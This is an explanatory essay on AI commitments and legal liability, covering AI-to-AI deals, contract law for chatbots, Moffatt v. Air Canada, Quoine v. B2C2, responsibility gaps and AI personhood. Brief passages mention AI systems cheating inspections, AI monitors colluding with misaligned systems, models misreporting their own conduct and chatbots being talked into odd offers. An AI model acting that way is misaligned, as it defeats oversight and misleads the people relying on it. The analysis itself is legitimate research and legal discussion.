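Yudkowsky and Soares think some machines could make binding deals with each other. They describe work at their institute on programs that can read each other's code. One, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is quite different. People can't use this method with an AI system because they can't read its mind well enough to prove what it will do, let alone what it will do after becoming superintelligent.

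Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* examines such methods in more detail, mainly for commitments between AI systems. She defines commitment ability as the power to give others an accurate picture of what one intends to do. Inspecting a system would be the most direct way to get that picture, but modern systems are hard to interpret. Researchers still can't fully explain the nervous system of a worm with only 302 neurons. A system could also set up something in its surroundings before the inspection to help it cheat afterwards.

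She also considers a far more powerful arbitrator, which several AI systems could build together so that none of them controlled it. It would judge whether each system meant what it said. But it would need much more computing power than the systems it judged, and the deals it made possible would have to be worth more than that computing power.

Another method takes fewer resources because it relies on existing trust. If system A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, B can vouch for C to A. Similarly, a developer might ask an older model that it understands well to check a newer one, although this would fail if the two models colluded.

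*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* shows how such checking could break down across a population of AI systems. Let x be the share of resources that aligned systems leave to humans, q the chance that monitors detect a misaligned system that keeps this share, and σ the sanction it then faces. Misaligned systems spread if the expected sanction, σq, is less than the x they gain. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection becomes less likely as misaligned systems become more common. For example, if the expected sanction starts at twice x, misaligned systems spread once they make up more than half the population.

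Reputation may be a stronger reason to trust human promises than an AI system's. Redwood Research recommends that companies start building a record of keeping small deals with models now, so that later models will have evidence that people honor them. A superintelligence that no longer needed partners would not have this reason to maintain a good reputation.

### Being bound and being predictable

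European powers made treaties with Native American tribes and broke some of them once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares use this history to show how promises fail when power becomes very unequal. It also shows that a party can be bound by a promise without being likely to keep it. A scheduler can also send reminders reliably without owing them to anyone. A moral or legal obligation doesn't by itself make behaviour predictable, since behaviour often depends on incentives.

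Yudkowsky and Soares blur the distinction between being bound by a promise and being made to keep it when they say that most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at four. A young child's promise has little force because she barely understands what she is promising, but a system that can negotiate with a company may understand. A person who makes a promise at thirty and is much wiser by fifty is still bound by it. If an AI system could make promises at all, becoming more intelligent would not obviously release it from them, even if nothing could make it keep them.

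The proposal to pay early systems depends mostly on their being predictable. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* requires only that a system behave better when people offer it deals, and that it respond to whether they follow through. Ants fail this test because honey will lure them to a spot even if someone took it away from them the day before. A system could pass without being under any obligation, so someone who thinks machines cannot promise could still support the proposal as a way to reward good behavior. The company, however, has to be legally bound, because the model needs some assurance that it will be paid after it has done its part.

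Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires the AI system to be legally bound as well, because a court cannot order a party to pay damages for breach if that party had no duty to perform. They want the system to be bound because of the effect on incentives, and their argument doesn't require it to be conscious or to have moral duties.

A moral obligation would add most where incentives are missing, because a promise is supposed to bind even when the promisor gains nothing by keeping it. But a developer is badly placed to obtain such an obligation from its own model, given de Kenessey's point about coercion and deception. The developer can delete or retrain a model that refuses to promise, and it can plant false beliefs in the model before asking. The model behind the furniture shop's assistant might then report every faulty offer, as it said it would, but the developer could demand those reports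 only as the software's owner, not as a promisee.

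## How contract law treats commitments made by software

A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that courts will enforce. Only legal persons can make one, and these include companies but not software. A court therefore asks whether the message from the furniture shop's assistant binds the shop, and then whether the message is the kind of promise that courts enforce. It doesn't have to settle whether the assistant itself can promise anything.

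Even if the message binds the shop, the customer may gain little from it. Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return (consideration). A customer who agrees to send her sofa back early in exchange for a refund by Friday has given consideration. If she gave nothing in return for the reminder, there probably wouldn't be a contract even if the shop's manager had offered it in person. American courts, however, sometimes enforce a promise because someone foreseeably relied on it.

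### Instrument, electronic agent or limited authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law offers the simplest treatment, classing software as an instrument that can be neither principal nor agent. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user faces the same legal consequences as the user of any other faulty tool.

Many legislatures have turned this idea into a rule of attribution, which treats a computer's output as the act of whoever uses the computer. Courts therefore do not have to find a human who intended each message.

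Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts instead treat software somewhat like a human agent with limited authority, without making it a legal person. Roman law offers a precedent, since slaves could make contracts for their masters even though they had no legal standing of their own. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed, and apparent authority to do what the principal's conduct has led outsiders to reasonably believe is allowed.

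This approach is attractive because a company would not be bound by everything its software writes. The main obstacle in American law is that the *Restatement* requires an agent to consent.

### The American statute on electronic agents

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that states can enact. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

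The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. A web shop's ordering system and the furniture shop's assistant both qualify. Despite the word "agent", the drafters described such software as a tool with no will of its own.

The central rules are in section 14, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* follows the model text closely:

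- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms.
- An electronic agent and a human can form a contract, for instance when the human freely does something that she has reason to know will make the software complete the deal.
- The ordinary law of contract determines the terms.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is meant to rule out the argument that there is no contract because no human intended one. In its drafters' view, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and using it. Section 9 treats an electronic agent's messages as the acts of the person who uses it, so a company cannot attribute them to the machine.

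The Act gives customers more protection against their own errors than it gives companies against errors by their software. A customer who mistakenly orders ten sofas instead of one can undo the order under section 10 if the software gave her no chance to catch the error, such as a confirmation screen. She must report the error promptly, follow the shop's reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms of sale. If the shop's assistant makes the error, the shop has to rely on the general law of mistake.

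The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. But they expected that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite those instructions, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a newer set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and has published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

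The text covers any computer system that can act without a human having to review or intervene. It applies whether or not the same input always produces the same output, so it includes language models. UNCITRAL avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that software has a will of its own.

Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 attributes the system's act by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on or, if they have not agreed on one, to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. For the refund, these factors point to the furniture shop rather than the developer. If a customer sent her own AI agent to buy a sofa, most of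 them would point to her.

A party cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Unlike the philosophical accounts of proxies, article 7 therefore attributes the offer of a reminder to the shop even though nobody there authorised it. But UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, so other law determines whether the shop owes anything.

Countries may also enact article 8, an optional rule on unexpected actions. It starts from the principle that whoever uses a system in trade bears the risk of what the system does, and then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on the system's action if:

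- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

UNCITRAL made the article optional because many countries already have rules on mistake that it might disturb. Under Article 10, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law or of a contract merely by citing its use of an automated system.

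Other bodies are adapting these rules to AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes a new text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws, including this one. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that businesses could put in their own contracts, though the institute had not approved them by late May 2026. None of these texts has the force of law by itself. An American court deciding whether an AI agent's purchase bound its user would still start from the 1999 Act and general contract law.

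### The shop's refund

Suppose the customer agrees to send her sofa back on Monday, sooner than she has to, and in return the assistant promises her $600 by Friday. The shop's returns policy allows ten days.

If the assistant is an instrument, its message is the shop's own. A manager who misread the policy and wrote "by Friday" would have committed the shop to that date, because courts generally interpret an agreement by what the words would reasonably convey, not by what one side privately meant. The shop would also be bound if the manager's tool got the date wrong. It would be bound under a statute on electronic agents too, and the customer would not have to show that anyone at the shop intended to agree.

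On Chopra and White's approach, the assistant had actual authority if the shop told it to settle refunds and left the date open. If the shop told it to keep to ten days, it had no actual authority to offer Friday, but it probably had apparent authority, because the shop had put the assistant in its chat window to deal with refunds and the customer couldn't see the assistant's instructions.

The shop therefore owes the refund by Friday under all three treatments. The promise to send a reminder probably counts as the shop's too, since customers have no reason to think that a shop would forbid its assistant to send one. But the shop must send it under contract only if it was part of what the customer got for returning the sofa early. If the assistant added the promise afterwards as a courtesy, the shop probably has no contractual duty to keep it.

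### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot also concerned a refund, but it was not based on a contract or a promise. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, as it explained on a web page linked in the chatbot's answer.

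Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and back for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided mostly in Moffatt's favour in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The member considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website, and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies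 are normally liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work.

The tribunal decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. Moffatt had to show five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
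- The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct information was on the linked page, but it did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price.

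An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Air Canada offered no evidence of a different figure, so the tribunal used this one and added taxes and charges. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between that total and what Moffatt had paid. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The tribunal made two mistakes in its calculation, both in the airline's favour. The tickets cost C$1,640.36 in total, but it used C$1,630.36. By its own figures, the reduced fares with taxes and charges come to C$969.48, but it used C$979.48. The damages should have been C$670.88.

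Moffatt received roughly what a claim for breaking a promise of the reduced fare would have won. This may be why a *Washington Post* headline said the chatbot had "promised" a discount. Business Law Today, which cites the headline, points out that the ruling did not come from a court. The legal ground matters for later cases because someone who sues on a contract doesn't normally have to prove carelessness or reliance. Moffatt's claim would probably have failed if Air Canada had taken reasonable care with its chatbot, or if Moffatt had planned to fly at full price anyway.

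The ruling also leaves open whether a company can disclaim what its chatbot writes. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. A shop with a clear notice beside its chat window would have a better argument, although consumer law might limit the notice's effect.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*

In the other leading case, a contract dispute, software acted on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it using its own program. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. That program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and within six days few such orders were left.

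The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, as possibly unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed his software to use a price of 10 bitcoin per ether if it found too few orders to calculate a normal price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.

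Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held by four judges to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that a risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the contract gave it no such right. The court also rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for it. The courts left damages for a separate stage.

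Quoine's main defence was that the sales were invalid because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. If the other party should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

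The programs on both sides were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he set the fallback price, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned before the trades.

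The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The judge also found that Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely and did not know about the fault at the exchange. The majority accepted these findings, so the defence failed. They also held that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term. The software had bought at the best available price, as its makers intended. The buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

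Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had criticised the trial judge's similar reasoning because a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake. That answer is reasonable for a price the programmer typed in himself, but much harder to apply to a language model. Nobody at the furniture shop or the developer wrote "by Friday", so there may be no moment when anyone could have considered who would accept it. The trial judge expected the law to develop further once software could be said to have "a mind of its own".

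The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The next morning, Boonen himself emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court should let the trades be undone, since nobody else depended on them yet. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority objected that the parties had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed a trade before it took effect, and had not bargained for a right to review it afterwards. That is a strong reason to hold professional traders to their programs' deals, but a weaker reason to hold someone to a deal made by typing into a shop's chat window.

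### An offer that must be a mistake

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant offers the customer a $2,000 sofa for $2, and she accepts. Her $2 counts as consideration, because courts do not usually ask whether a price is fair. Because the buyer is human, a court can ask what she knew herself and doesn't need to examine a programmer's state of mind.

Singapore's courts had faced a similar case in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). A web shop listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854 and automatically confirmed the orders. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was an error. But an employee had entered that price by accident, whereas the furniture shop's assistant produced its offer while working more or less as designed. On the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, the shop may have been mistaken only about how its assistant would behave, not about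 a term of the sale. Such a mistake does not make a contract void, even if the buyer knows about it. A court could avoid this result by holding that no reasonable customer would take the message for a serious offer.

The rules differ most for a customer who honestly fails to notice an error that she should have noticed.

| Rule | What the shop must show to escape the sale | If she should have noticed but did not |
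|---|---|---|
| American law of mistake | She had reason to know of the mistake, and the shop did not bear the risk of it | The shop can probably escape |
| Singapore, common law | She actually knew of a mistake about a term | The sale stands |
| Singapore, equity | She should have known, and she behaved unconscionably | The sale probably stands |
| UNCITRAL's article 8 | The shop could not reasonably have expected the offer, and she knew or should have known this | She cannot rely on the offer |
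| Limited authority | A reasonable customer would not believe that the shop had allowed the offer | There is no sale |

Two of these rules could cause trouble for a shop that uses a language model. An American court might decide that a company that lets one quote prices accepts the risk of a bad quote. Article 8 protects only a party that could not reasonably have expected the action, and shops increasingly know that customers can talk chatbots into strange offers. As this weakness becomes better known, it will be harder for a shop to argue that an offer to sell a sofa for $2 was unexpected. The shop could reply that it had no reason to expect this particular offer, and UNCITRAL's guide gives that reading some support because it looks at the circumstances of the particular action.

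Chopra and White's approach handles the $2 sofa most easily, because the shop never gave the assistant actual authority to sell at that price and no reasonable customer would think it had. But if the assistant takes 15% off a sofa when the shop's instructions allow only 10%, the customer has no reason to suspect anything, and the shop is bound under every rule in the table.

The difficulty from *Quoine* arises again if the customer's own AI agent, shopping for her, accepts the $2 offer while she is asleep. If she told it to look for pricing errors, that instruction would count against her under the majority's approach. If she asked only for the cheapest sofa, she might be able to keep the bargain, whereas Mance would ask what she would have thought on seeing the price. Article 8 refers to what a reasonable person in her situation should have known, but the guide does not explain whether to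 assume that this person saw the offer.

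## Who answers when a machine's commitment fails or causes harm

Contract law can determine whether the shop owes the furniture customer a refund by Friday. It helps her less if the reminder never comes and she pays a bank charge as a result, and it rarely helps someone harmed by the AI system of a company she never dealt with. In those cases somebody has to explain what happened, pay for the loss, accept a sanction, and change the system to prevent a repeat, though the same party need not do all four.

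The table applies the four answers about who promised to the furniture shop's refund and reminder.

| View | Who must explain | Who compensates | Who can face a sanction | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company promises through the machine | The shop | The shop | The shop | The shop (instructions and tools) and the developer (the model) |
| Each part promises its own behaviour | Each part, for what it controls | Nobody, unless someone promised a remedy | Any part that others can stop trusting or using | Whoever controls the faulty part |
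| The AI system promises in its own right | The assistant | The assistant, if it owns anything | The assistant, if it has something to lose | The shop and the developer |
| Nobody promised | The shop, for putting the assistant to use | The shop, if it was careless, and perhaps the developer | The shop and perhaps the developer | The shop and the developer |

The last column hardly changes from row to row. Even someone who thinks the assistant made the promise has to ask the shop to install a scheduler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what went wrong after a failure, and that complex systems make it harder to tell who was responsible. The assistant is a poor source for that account, since Shin found that what models write about their own conduct can differ from what they did. A useful explanation would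 come from the shop's logs and the developer's tests.

The case for holding companies accountable is strong whether or not AI systems can make promises. The main objection is that holding them accountable may be unfair, because a company can't fully control or predict what a learning machine will do.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias makes the best-known version of this objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts (the knowledge, or foresight, condition) and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them (the control condition).

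Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who is responsible when an ordinary machine causes harm. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle that burned normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

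Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a self-steering vehicle on Mars that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and injures a child as it runs around the apartment.

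Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. Someone who writes a conventional program can read every line and correct it. A neural network stores its knowledge in numerical weights, and people can only infer what it has learned by testing it. If the network keeps learning while in use, it has to try things out, so some of its errors are part of how it works rather than flaws in its construction. A program that moves around the internet may also do damage long before its creator hears of it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be justly responsible for them. He calls such cases the responsibility gap, and he doesn't think society can realistically give the machines up.

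The size of the responsibility gap depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible for a harm. Matthias says in a note that knowing how often elevators fail doesn't help decide who is responsible for a particular failure. But people are often responsible because they knew about that kind of general risk. A driver who reads her messages at the wheel doesn't know whom she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone, but she knows the kind of harm she is risking and could put the phone away. Matthias concedes in another note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly warning of their dangers. He calls this a different point, although it would give many victims someone to blame.

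By that standard, the furniture shop's reminder leaves little or no responsibility gap, because the shop could have found out about such offers and installed a scheduler. Unlike Matthias's machines, many deployed language models also have weights that stay fixed while they serve customers. Customers therefore use the same model the developer tested, although it may still respond unexpectedly to a new question.

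Matthias's argument is stronger where everyone has taken proper care. He describes a system for detecting lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. That was probably the right choice, but a healthy woman who gets a false alarm may spend money on treatment and weeks in fear. She has suffered a loss, though perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

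### Paying without being at fault

Someone can still owe compensation to the person harmed. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and concludes that manufacturers can be neither blamed nor held liable for what they could not predict. But the law often separates the two, and makes people pay for harm that was not their fault.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a delivery driver for the furniture shop runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the shop pays. Applying this to software takes an extra step, because a program isn't a legal person and so can't commit a wrong. A court could instead ask whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. That test works for a misquoted returns policy, but less well for mistakes no clerk would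 make or tasks no human could perform.

Under strict liability, someone can be liable for harm without having done anything wrong. Many legal systems apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, so a company that sets off explosives pays for a neighbour's broken windows however careful it was. Under the related rules of product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. The injured person has to prove the defect but, at least under the European rules, not that the manufacturer was careless.

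The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risk should bear the costs, and can spread them by charging every customer slightly more. Matthias himself mentions taxation and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. He does not explain why it would be unjust to make manufacturers buy the insurance.

This reply closes the part of the gap that concerns money. It doesn't show that anybody deserves blame, and a company that pays may still be unable to explain why the machine failed. The woman with the false alarm might accept the money and still want to know how it happened. The reply also doesn't answer Löhr, whose speech act responsibility gap concerns who owed the customer the promised act, not who pays when it doesn't happen.

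### What liability leads an owner to do

Liability also affects how much care people take beforehand. Suppose the furniture shop uses an AI system to run its warehouse at night. Each year the system has a 1% chance of overheating the building and starting a fire that does $1,000,000 of damage to the neighbours' homes. A sensor that costs $6,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%.

If the shop must pay for all the damage, its expected cost (the chance of a fire times the amount it would have to pay) is:

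Without the sensor: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

With the sensor: 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,000

The sensor saves the shop $8,000 a year in expected damages and costs $6,000, so a shop that wants to save money will install it.

Now suppose the law treats the AI system as the only party liable, and it holds $100,000. The neighbours can't collect more than that, so the sums become:

Without the sensor: 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

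With the sensor: 0.002 × $100,000 = $200

The sensor now saves $800 and still costs $6,000. The shop has no financial reason to buy it, even if the $100,000 came from the shop. An AI system that cared about its own money would have no reason to buy it either. The neighbours bear an expected loss of $9,000 a year that nobody will reimburse. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who could not pay for the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it.

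The $6,000 sensor lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the liable party stands to lose at least $6,000 / 0.008 = $750,000. An AI system would need that much in assets of its own, or an insurance policy that created the same incentive. An insurer that covered the full $1,000,000 would charge at least $10,000 a year without the sensor and could charge about $2,000 with it. That saving is more than the sensor costs, which restores the original incentive, provided the insurer can check that the sensor is installed and works.

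A rule based on carelessness can produce the same precaution. If a court would call it careless to save $6,000 by leaving the neighbours with $8,000 of extra risk, the shop will buy the sensor. The neighbours then bear the remaining risk, because a careful shop owes them nothing if a fire starts anyway. Under strict liability the shop bears that risk too. If the system earns only $7,000 a year, it isn't worth running, because with the sensor it costs the shop and its neighbours $8,000 together. A strictly liable shop would lose $1,000 a year and switch it off, while a shop liable only for carelessness would make $1,000 and keep it on.

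These figures assume that the shop knows the probabilities, which companies rarely do with a new technology. Strict liability at least puts the cost of a wrong guess on the party best able to learn the probabilities, but a single fire could then ruin a small firm that had done everything right.

### Whether an AI system should be a legal person

Some people have proposed making AI systems themselves liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which asked the European Commission to study several options. One was to eventually create a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and stated that for now responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

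The case for legal personality begins with the person an AI system injures, who may face a developer, a deployer, a hosting company and several suppliers, each blaming the others. If the system were a legal person with a registered name and its own fund of money, the victim could sue it and leave the others to argue among themselves. Companies are a precedent. Their separate legal personality limits how much investors can lose, and most people accept this even though it sometimes leaves creditors unpaid. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would go further by letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the systems gain more from trade than from conflict.

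Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied to the Parliament in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, and the law has given different combinations of them to companies and other things that aren't human. But they judge the idea by whether it would make people better off, and they think it wouldn't.

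They worry that people would use electronic persons as a shield. A company could assign a risky activity to a legally separate machine with few assets, as in the warehouse example, and keep the profits. They also worry that such a machine might violate people's rights and that nobody could meaningfully hold it to account. They illustrate the danger with the International Tin Council, which several states set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and the English courts decided that its creditors could not recover their losses from the member states because the Council was a separate legal person.

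Defenders of legal personhood for AI systems can answer that a legislature need not shield owners so effectively. It could require every electronic person to carry $1,000,000 of insurance, or keep the owner liable as well. These conditions would solve most of the problem, but they would remove much of the reason for the new status, because a legislature can require owners to register and insure their systems without making the systems persons, as many countries do with cars. Legal personhood would then add little for the victim, though it might still matter to someone who thinks AI systems have interests of their own or wants them to be able to make bargains.

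The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a judgment against a company hurts people who could have prevented the harm, and a judgment against an electronic person might not.

The Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it said in a resolution on civil liability for AI that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary. Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI system. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from personhood and keep people and companies responsible for harm the systems cause.

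These laws determine who can appear in court, unless a legislature repeals them. They don't refute the philosophical view that a machine could make a promise, any more than they show that animals have no interests. But even if that view were right, the furniture customer could not sue the assistant in those states.

### California: no defence that the AI acted alone

Once a legislature has decided that a machine can't answer in court, it has to decide how much a company can still blame the machine's independence. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, defendants may not argue that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" if they "developed, modified, or used" the system that allegedly harmed the person suing. The rule, in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has been in force since January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow but targeted, and connects it to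 a 1979 IBM maxim that computers cannot be held accountable.

The section still allows other defences, so a company can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how far somebody else was at fault. AB 316 also doesn't create strict liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, describes the existing general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. A claimant who relies on that rule must still prove such a failure. The analysis lists the California Federation of Labor Unions as a supporter of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

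In Matthias's terms, California has removed only half of the objection. A company can't avoid liability by saying that the machine was in control, but it can still say that it could not have foreseen the harm. If the furniture shop's assistant gave the wrong refund date and the customer sued over her bank charge, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the assistant chose the date by itself. It could argue that nobody would expect a late refund to lead to a bank charge, or that the developer sold it a faulty model. Neither argument looks very strong here, since customers often spend money that a shop has told them is coming.

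### Europe: software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

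Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias concluded almost the opposite, taking unpredictability as a reason not to hold the manufacturer liable.

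The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence keeps some role for foresight in the law, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what the company knew. Member states may remove it.

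The directive wouldn't help the furniture customer. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses such as a $30 bank charge. She would have to rely on contract law or on national rules about carelessness. Neighbours whose homes burned down because of a defective warehouse system could use the directive to claim compensation from the system's manufacturer.

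The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law, focused on harm during testing and on how to assign responsibility among the companies in a supply chain. The product rules are weak on testing because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it hadn't yet put the product on the market or into service.

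### American proposals to make developers pay

Members of the US Congress have proposed going beyond California's rule. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a bipartisan discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

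Because of the word "unintended", a developer could not avoid such liability merely by showing that it never meant the model to do what it did. The term "third parties" covers people who had no dealings with the company. The draft doesn't need to treat the model as a promisor or a legal person to establish this liability.

Its sponsors also want more than compensation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced an outline in November that listed incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs said that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". In the terms of the table above, incident reports make a company explain, penalties sanction it, and emergency orders let an outsider change what the system does. Hashim and colleagues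 point out that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Other proposals differ mainly in whom they target. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable. It argues that they would then make models safe before release instead of after a disaster. The warehouse figures support that argument, but only for developers who could pay for a disaster. Beyond some limit, further harm costs even a very large company nothing, and the law's supporters have mass harms in mind.

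### The Medicare breach

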